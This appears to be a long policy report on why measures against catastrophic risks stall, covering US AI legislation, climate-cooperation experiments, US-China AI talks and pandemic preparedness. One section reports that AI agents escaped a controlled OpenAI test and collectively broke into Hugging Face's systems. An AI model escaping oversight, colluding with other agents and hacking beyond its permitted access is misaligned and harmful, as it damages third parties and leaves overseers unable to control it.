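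Democrats also disagree about who should handle such bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the new House, said in October that he might create a special panel on AI. Some future committee chairs lobbied against it in November to protect their jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. A chair decides which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains, so each could lose some of that power to a panel. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader. His challenger had supported a joint committee on AI, but Schumer has not said whether he does. A special panel might speed up legislation by putting one group in charge of the whole subject, but it could also become another place where bills stall.

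Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a law alone. With 56 senators, it needs four Republicans to end debate. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future reminded supporters of regulation that nothing could pass "without 60 votes in the Senate". Overriding a president's veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, which would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour.

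Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement. In September he and the heads of six technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Reuters points out that it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. The accord may get companies used to audits that a law could later require, but it could also give a reluctant senator a reason to put off legislation.

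### Why some states passed laws and Utah did not

California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI safety. According to Janssen's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026), New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 with smaller fines than first proposed, and it resembles California's law. Bills in this field are often weakened before they become law. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill by Scott Wiener in 2024 and signed a narrower, less strict one by Wiener a year later.

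Committees, second chambers and governors can also block bills in the states. But Democrats controlled all of these in the three states, and none of the three has an equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills, so a determined sponsor had fewer independent people to persuade.

Republicans control Utah's legislature and governorship, and a Republican, Doug Fiefia, wrote HB 286. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that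 Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat a sitting Republican senator in the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

The president has no formal power over a state legislature, but he can still block bills through his party, at least where it holds the majority. Fiefia's victory suggests that Republican voters in his district did not hold the bill against him, although they may have chosen him for other reasons. The senators who dropped the bill may have cared more about the White House's goodwill or agreed with its objections.

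### What the incidents with AI agents changed

In July 2026 a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). One might expect such a focusing event to push a stalled measure forward.

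Public opinion hardly changed. In October 2026, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The share of adults who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Support for regulation was already high in May, before the attack, so fewer people were left to persuade.

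The incidents had a clearer effect on what politicians proposed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill to let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Another proposal would have a federal institute write security standards for organisations that use agents. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus, an informal group of legislators, to assess future incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. In mid-September 107 House Democrats had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House remained in recess until after the election.

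Some proposals that now look like a response to the attack predate it. The June draft already required developers to report incidents and undergo audits. The incidents left every veto point in place. In early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on the core ideas for a law.

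### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation for the lack of a federal law is that Congress has had little time. The FRONTIER Act was less than five months old in early December, and many American laws take years to pass. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act passed within six months in 2022, but only after lawmakers removed the committee it proposed, and it mainly required a report. It is too early to say that Congress has failed to regulate frontier AI, though Congress is already late by the standards of people who expect dangerous systems soon.

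Money and lobbying by the industry explain less of the delay than the campaign coverage suggests. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws almost unanimously even though the industry wanted it, and much of the opposition to the June draft came from people who want more regulation. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, objected to any limit on state laws. So did Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, who said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" when Congress stalled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. However, campaign records leave out private lobbying, and the smaller fines in New York show that an industry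 can shape a law without blocking it.

Those critics and the draft's sponsors disagreed in good faith about what would help. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, argued that fifty sets of rules would make the United States fall behind China. Carson thought a single federal rule would leave nobody able to react to new harms. Both concerns are reasonable, and a poll finding that 80% of people want the public interest put first does not show which matters more.

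Advocates of safety also disagree about the remedy, so a legislator who shares their aims could still vote against some of their bills. The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on reports and audits, which assumes that companies can make their systems safe enough if someone checks their work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI systems that exceed human abilities (superintelligence) and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. A ban and pause make sense if nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

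But disagreement cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress has not enacted even the ideas that have wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. One reason these have not passed is that their sponsors tied them to preemption of state laws, which gave Republicans and the industry a reason to support the bill and many Democrats a reason to oppose it. Without preemption, the bill loses some of the votes it needs to reach 60 in the Senate. The veto points therefore make the disagreement more damaging, because a legislature that needed only a simple majority could pass the popular parts first and debate preemption later.

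The explanation that voters give AI regulation low priority also fits the evidence, though less fully. Politicians of both parties reacted within months when voters turned against data centres, which people can see and hear and which may raise their bills. Few of the same voters could say what the FRONTIER Act contains, so a member of Congress who does nothing about audits of frontier models has little to fear from them.

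The Congress that opens on 3 January 2027 should help to distinguish these explanations. If House Democrats pass a frontier AI bill and it falls a few votes short in the Senate or the president vetoes it, the veto points will have been decisive. If they control the committees but still cannot choose between audits and a ban, disagreement over remedies will have been a more serious problem than the obstacles in the Senate. If they hold hearings mainly on data centres and electricity bills, they will probably be following their voters' priorities.

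## Measures that depend on other countries

A government with enough votes to pass a measure may still decide against it because of what other countries will do. A stable climate is a public good, so each country is tempted to leave the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to others. Acting alone may also benefit a rival. If only one of two neighbouring countries taxes the carbon from steelmaking, some of its steelworks may move to the other and keep emitting there.

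Economists often describe this as a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. The threat of a catastrophe can change this incentive if everyone knows how much action would prevent the disaster, because a country that does less than its share may then bring the disaster on itself.

### A game with a threshold

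Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player received €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a joint project. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to all ten players, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players also got €20 for taking part, so that nobody would end up out of pocket. Leaving that fee aside, a player's payoff in euros was

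*payoff = 11 − cost of own chips + 0.05 × chips bought by the group − 15 if the group bought fewer than 150*

If everyone buys 15 chips, the ten cheap ones and five expensive ones, each player spends €6, gets €7.50 from the project and ends with €12.50. If one player buys nothing, the group has only 135 of the 150 chips it needs, and that player ends with €2.75. So it pays to contribute as long as the others do. But if nobody else contributes, one player cannot reach 150 alone and should buy nothing either. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, and the players have to settle on the better of the two outcomes.

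Now suppose that a spinning wheel sets the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 after the players have bought their chips. Only 200 chips make the group completely safe. If everyone buys 20, each player ends with €10. A player who skips the ten expensive chips saves €10 and loses €0.50 from the project. Skipping them also raises the chance of the €15 loss from zero to 10%, which costs €1.50 on average, so that player can expect to end with €18. If all ten players skip them, the group has 100 chips and almost certainly suffers the loss.

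| Chips bought by every player | Payoff if the threshold is 150 | Average payoff if the threshold is between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −€4 | −€4 |
| 10 | €0 | €0 |
| 15 | €12.50 | €5 |
| 20 | €10 | €10 |

### What the students did

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game with ten groups each, 400 students in all. Before buying, every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, neither of which was binding. The players practised five times and then played once for money.

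| Version | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

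When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed more but bought only about half as much, and most broke their pledges. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

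These players' guesses about where the threshold would fall were close to the true average, so misperception of the risk doesn't explain the collapse. They were also not entirely selfish. Many bought only the ten cheap chips, but purely selfish players would have bought none.

### Why an uncertain loss did no harm

If only the size of the loss is uncertain, players still know that 150 chips will prevent it. Even at the smallest possible loss of €10, a player who held back while the other nine contributed would end with €7.75 instead of €12.50. The average loss would have to fall to about €5 before holding back paid off. So experts can disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be without giving countries a reason to hold back, as long as even the milder forecasts are bad enough.

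An uncertain threshold makes each contribution less decisive. With a known threshold of 150, the 150th chip prevents disaster. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 from the project, but the chip costs €1.

The same reasoning shows how precise the science would have to be. Let *R* be the width of the range in chips. A player who expects the others to pay for complete safety will buy the last expensive chip only if

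*15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1*

*R* can therefore be at most about 15. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would not make cooperation succeed in this game. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted a similar dividing line, where cooperation succeeds if the uncertainty is small and fails if it is large. Their experiments strongly supported the prediction. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks the uncertainty about the real climate threshold can never be reduced to nearly zero.

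Unlike the ten students in the game, who had equal budgets, countries differ in wealth and in exposure to the danger. They also meet repeatedly, so they can punish a country that breaks its word. The game is therefore better evidence of how incentives change with the threshold than of how often real negotiations will fail.

### When countries succeed

In a theoretical paper on climate treaties, Barrett argues that countries can avoid a catastrophe together when staying below its threshold is worth far more than it costs. They need no court or police force to enforce the agreement, because a country that broke it would suffer the catastrophe too. According to the 2012 experiments, countries must also know where the threshold lies.

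A treaty has to give countries that would otherwise stay out another reason to take part. Barrett and Dannenberg describe two ways to do this. One is to set a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, which is how the MARPOL treaty limited the oil that tankers release at sea. The other is to restrict trade with countries that stay out, which works only once enough countries have joined. For example, a country might save $100 million by ignoring a treaty. If the members buy little from it, a trade ban might cost it $20 million, so it will stay out. If most of its customers have joined, the ban might cost it $300 million, so it will join.

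### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments acted on a well-supported theory and this alarming observation, signing the protocol in September 1987 before researchers had settled what caused the "ozone hole". The strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible came from flights over Antarctica that season, and most of it appeared after the signing.

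Their first step was also limited. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade, and agreed only in 1990 to phase them out. Substitutes made this easier. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop replacements for other uses if regulation created a market for them. The few companies that made most of the world's CFCs could hope to sell the replacements.

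The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound almost alone. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching, and both joined within two years.

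These conditions came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The United States may not have needed the treaty's incentives, because its officials expected the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the costs even if other countries did nothing. The trade ban and the fund probably mattered more for countries that expected to gain less.

### What climate change lacks

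In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments chose 2°C as the limit for global warming but relied on voluntary pledges, which Barrett and Dannenberg say virtually guaranteed that the world would exceed it. Scientists have proposed many thresholds for climate change, all uncertain. One widely discussed paper put the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. By the logic of the game, such a range gives each country little reason to make the last costly cut.

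Substitutes for fossil fuels are harder to find than substitutes for CFCs were. Wind and solar power now compete with coal in many places, but nothing equally cheap yet replaces fossil fuels in aviation or much of heavy industry. Trade restrictions are also harder to design, because almost every product takes energy to make and its emissions depend on how the factory works. The European Union has introduced a charge on the carbon emitted in making some imports, such as steel and cement, but most world trade falls outside it. The ozone fund has cost a few billion dollars over more than three decades, whereas in 2024 governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 to help poorer countries deal with climate change.

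Cheaper clean energy reduces the need for a treaty, because a country that saves money by building solar farms will build them whatever its neighbours do.

### Whether slowing AI hands the lead to China

With AI, governments worry less about free riders than about a rival getting ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

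Others think the danger is too great to put the race first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, she said this "can't wait until 2027". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people. If such systems cannot be controlled, building them first would bring little benefit. China's president, Xi Jinping, says AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", though China is behind and has an obvious interest in sharing.

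American voters are almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 51% wanted it to coordinate and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently.

An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an AI disaster would do 100 units of harm to each of two countries. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both countries race, 8% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. The country that is ahead gains 4 units, and the one behind loses 4.

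| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country races | −10 | −8 + 4 = −4 |
| Your country holds back | −8 − 4 = −12 | −2 |

Holding back alone is a mistake, as those who worry about China say. But if its rival also holds back, a country does best to do the same, so this is a coordination game and an agreement could last. If being ahead is worth 10 units instead of 4, racing against a restrained rival yields +2, and the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. The argument from competition is therefore strong against a pause by one country. It also rules out a joint pause only if a lead is worth a good deal compared with the added danger, or if neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word. Nobody knows the real figures, and because the danger is uncertain, each side can choose figures that favour racing.

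The argument also depends on the measure and the size of the lead. Audits and incident reports, such as those in the FRONTIER Act before Congress, would slow companies much less than a pause. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making advanced chips. If its models were as far behind, American companies would have time for safety checks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

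### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House did not give a starting date for the channel or specify which incidents it would cover.

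Such a channel is easier to agree on than a limit on AI development, because a warning about a runaway program helps both countries without setting either back in the AI race. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on. Congress has yet to require such reports, and its delay could also weaken the international channel.

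On 10 November, Bessent said both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention a separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have held one privately.

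VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the military understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and the two have not decided what counts as a major military action. It may still be useful as a shared norm that officers on both sides can cite, but neither government would be able to check whether the other was following it.

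Relations then worsened. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Beijing called this "economic coercion". WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that the United States warned American firms on 30 November about growing risks in China, and that China accused it of "smearing". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

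Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the chip controls withhold something valuable. But a country could escape the trade ban by joining the treaty, while the United States has not publicly offered China its best chips in return for accepting safety rules. The controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to cooperate. An offer of chips may also be losing its value, since Bessent says China has ordered few of the advanced chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own.

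## From a plan on paper to working preparation

A government can adopt a measure that needs no other country's agreement and still fail to make it work. Outsiders rarely find out, because most preparations for a catastrophe go unused for decades. Pandemics are the best-documented exception. Britain and the United States held pandemic exercises in the years before 2020 and recorded what was missing. Covid-19 then exposed what they had left undone.

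### The warning of September 2019

In 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts. The board's report *A world at risk* (2019) warned of a "very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The board also reviewed earlier panels' recommendations from after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. It found that governments and agencies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all.

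The board asked for seven actions and set progress indicators for September 2020. Some indicators were easy to check, such as whether the 59 countries that already had a national plan for health security had each named a coordinator. Others, such as "fewer, but better harmonized coordination mechanisms", were so vague that almost anyone could claim success. The board could not compel anyone to act, and the pandemic began halfway through the year it had allowed.

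### Exercise Cygnus

Britain had received a more specific warning from Exercise Cygnus in October 2016. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency partnerships and six prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario started in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the vaccine the government had ordered had not yet arrived. Up to half the population would be affected, and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual could die.

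Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) called the command structure sound but concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The agency, which had run the exercise, drew 22 lessons from it. Nobody had an overview of the plans, and some of those mentioned in the 2011 national strategy no longer existed. Planners had only guessed how the public would react to mass burials. The health service intended to move hospital patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could take them.

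According to the UK Government's *About Exercise Cygnus*, ministers accepted all the recommendations, and officials had "taken forward" actions on all 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* cites a progress table from June 2020 in which 14 of the 22 were still incomplete. Both can be true, because a lesson counts as "taken forward" once work on it starts. Britain had finished only eight in almost four years. The finished work included a draft emergency bill and some planning for excess deaths. Officials had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or reviewing the 2011 strategy.

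The Inquiry traced how the work stalled. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning the main conclusion of Cygnus, and never met again. It had asked for a board of officials to carry out the work, which the board aimed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 a senior official warned that the programme lacked resources, and in April 2018 ministers promised another update in early 2019. The board then did not meet for a year, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring.

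Brexit is only part of the explanation, since the programme had missed its first deadline before Brexit preparations took priority. The Inquiry concluded that the programme would have finished late anyway. Two former ministers argued that the Brexit work helped with Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy.

### Plans for the wrong disease

Cygnus tested how Britain would cope with an influenza pandemic that was already widespread, but not whether anyone could stop the virus from spreading at the start. The Inquiry considered it understandable that governments gave influenza priority, because it was the biggest predictable threat from infectious disease, but criticised them for effectively excluding other diseases.

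Officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with up to 650 contacts. It produced 12 actions. One was to write a paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak in 2015, and another was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was responsible for assigning the actions but never did, and nobody completed either of these two. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems sooner if it had understood the Asian response earlier.

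Nobody asked what would happen if a disease like the one in Exercise Alice spread as widely as the one in Exercise Cygnus. After the Ebola epidemic, England had opened four centres for dangerous airborne infections, with two beds each. The Inquiry considers the programme a success for small outbreaks, but its eight beds were of little use against Covid-19.

A plan designed only for coronaviruses would repeat the mistake. Suppose the next pandemic has a 60% chance of being influenza. A plan that prevents 100 units of harm from influenza and none from other diseases would prevent 60 units on average. General measures, such as laboratories that can switch quickly to a new test, might prevent 75 units whatever the disease. The general measures are better here, but a planner who considers only the most likely pandemic would choose the influenza plan.

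### Crimson Contagion

The United States held a similar series of exercises between January and August 2019. A slide presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists an internal rehearsal at the federal health department, a regional one in Illinois, a seminar for federal agencies and a four-day exercise in August. In the scenario, a strain of bird influenza had begun to pass easily between people.

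In the scenario, tourists spread the virus from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, HuffPost reported. *Crimson Contagion*, an online summary based on an October 2019 draft report, also gives projections of 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. According to the draft, the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic, and participants were unsure which agency did what. The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, according to New York Times reporting cited by HuffPost.

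Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of failed implementation than Cygnus, because Covid-19 reached the United States only about five months after the August exercise. No administration could have built new mask factories in that time, though it could have settled which agency was in charge. The older record is stronger evidence. A report by the Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that experts and officials had warned about gaps in planning for decades. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a study by Congress's audit office, notes that the main agencies had nevertheless written a range of joint response plans.

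### Whether a good score meant readiness

Before the pandemic, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. The Global Health Security Index, which two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, supported this belief. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on things like laboratories, emergency plans and health care. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th. By the end of 2020, Britain and the United States had some of the highest reported death rates among rich countries. New Zealand and Vietnam had reported fewer than 100 deaths between them.

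Early studies found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to report more deaths. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no clear link between scores and infection rates, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

Defenders of the index object to comparing reported deaths, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and better records. Suppose a virus kills 2% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and infects the same share of people in two countries. In the first, 20% of people are over 65 and officials record every death. In the second, 5% are over 65 and officials record one death in three. The first country will report 4.8 deaths per 1,000 infections and the second 0.65, although neither controlled the virus better. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues, who included a leader of the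 index project, adjusted for age and missing deaths and found that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower excess mortality.

This makes the index more credible as a guide to how countries do on average, but it does not explain why the top-ranked country did so badly. The index measures what a country could do, but the outcome also depends on whether leaders use that capacity in time and whether people cooperate. The index also relied on published information, so a country could earn points for a strategy that its own officials knew was out of date.

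### Emergency money and regular money

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts during an outbreak and forget about them afterwards. American budgets follow this pattern. The table shows the emergency money that Congress approved for successive outbreaks.

| Year | Outbreak | Emergency funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Avian influenza | $3.8 billion |
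| 2009 | Swine influenza | $7.7 billion |
| 2014 | Ebola | $5.4 billion |
| 2016 | Zika | $1.1 billion |
| 2020 | Covid-19, first package only | $8.3 billion |

Between emergencies, state and local health departments depend on a regular federal grant for preparedness. It fell from about $940 million in 2002, the year after the anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2019. Prices rose by about 42% over the same period, so the grant lost roughly half its purchasing power.

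Emergency money can pay for lasting improvements. According to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, part of the Ebola money went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. But a health department can't hire experienced epidemiologists in a week, and it will hesitate to create permanent posts with temporary money. The next emergency may also use up what is left. In 2016, while Congress debated Zika funding, the Obama administration moved more than $500 million of unspent Ebola money to the new outbreak.

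Spending can fall after a crisis without neglect, since some purchases happen only once. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a stockpile that expires after five years. It then needs $200 million a year to replace what expires, so a cut from $1 billion to $200 million would still maintain the stockpile. If spending fell to $50 million a year, three-quarters of the stockpile would eventually disappear, though the government would still appear to have one.

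### Britain after the inquiry

In its January response to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said it had set up the single Cabinet committee the Inquiry wanted, with the health secretary as a member. The Inquiry had asked for the prime minister or deputy prime minister to chair it, but the government gave the job to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who runs the Cabinet Office. The government kept lead departments, arguing that the department that handles an issue every day has the best knowledge and contacts. That argument is reasonable for floods but weaker for a pandemic that closes schools and borders, and the government accepted that the Cabinet Office should do more in such cases.

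In autumn 2025, every government department took part in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. In March 2026, the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announced a replacement for the 2011 strategy. The new strategy covers a range of pathogens, which addresses the criticism that Britain had planned for the wrong disease. But several of its main promises had yet to be carried out. The government said it would draft a bill for all pandemic hazards, and that its health security agency would build the large-scale testing and contact tracing services that Britain lacked in 2020.

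Scottish ministers had promised that a group overseeing pandemic preparedness would meet every six months. According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress report from July, the group received a written update in early 2026 instead of meeting and had no date for its next meeting. A missed meeting does little harm in itself, but the British board that was meant to act on Cygnus also stopped meeting before the pandemic.

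Outsiders can now follow the work more easily. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard, and officials last updated the page in late November 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate tracker made by bereaved families. This second tracker is useful because the government would otherwise be the only judge of its own progress.

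Critics think Britain is still unprepared. IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic* reports a poll of 1,006 health service staff in which 69% were not confident that the country could deal with another pandemic. A solicitor for bereaved families said Britain was less able to make vaccines than at the start of Covid-19, while the government points to a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which makes vaccines in Oxfordshire. The poll is weak evidence of how prepared Britain is, because confidence was high in 2019 and was misplaced.

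### A treaty that waits for its annex

The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025, but left one of the hardest questions to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (WHO, 2026). Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that use them would share the resulting products. The agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

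Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them until its May 2027 meeting, though the Third World Network notes that the decision also allows for a special session in 2026. *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen. Otherwise, these countries would have to hand over their samples and trust others to send vaccines later.

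The Pandemic Agreement does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts its annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. The only earlier treaty of this kind, on tobacco control, took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, if the annex passes in May 2027, the agreement would take effect in early 2029, more than nine years after the first cases of Covid-19.

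The United States has rejected the agreement, and it left the WHO in January 2026. Its absence matters because American companies make many of the products the system is supposed to share. Eleven countries, including Russia, Italy, Poland, Israel and Iran, abstained when a committee approved the text in 2025. They can still join, and countries that voted in favour don't have to ratify it.

### An assessment with no one to act on it

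Implementation can also stall without an outbreak to interrupt it, as it did with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Congress asked for an assessment of dangers that, according to the online guide PolicyRisk, include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate shifts and emerging technologies. Researchers at the RAND Corporation (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024) wrote the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They treated artificial intelligence as the main technological danger, and concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

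After the assessment, the law requires the department to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the federal emergency plans, and to test it in a national exercise within a year of adding it. Any delay in the strategy therefore postpones the exercise too. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee that Congress cut from the bill would also have recommended ways to prepare. Without that committee, nobody has this subject as their main job.

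There is little public evidence that the department or FEMA has completed the strategy or the exercise. Some of the work may be secret or slow. But in March 2025 President Trump ordered responsibility for preparedness to shift towards state and local governments, which are poorly placed to plan for a nuclear war or a supervolcano. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so an administration can ignore the first one for two terms without missing the next deadline.

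### Why preparations stop halfway

Tasks often stall when they fall between organisations or depend on more than one. Public Health England told the Inquiry that it had never planned to carry out mass testing, and no other body had the job. In 2017 it reviewed health protection at ports and found no document setting out how agencies at the border should work together. In November 2019 officials agreed on a programme to improve this, but they had not completed it when Covid-19 arrived. Work in Wales was also held up, apparently because officials thought they should wait for the UK government to update the 2011 strategy, which it did not do before the pandemic.

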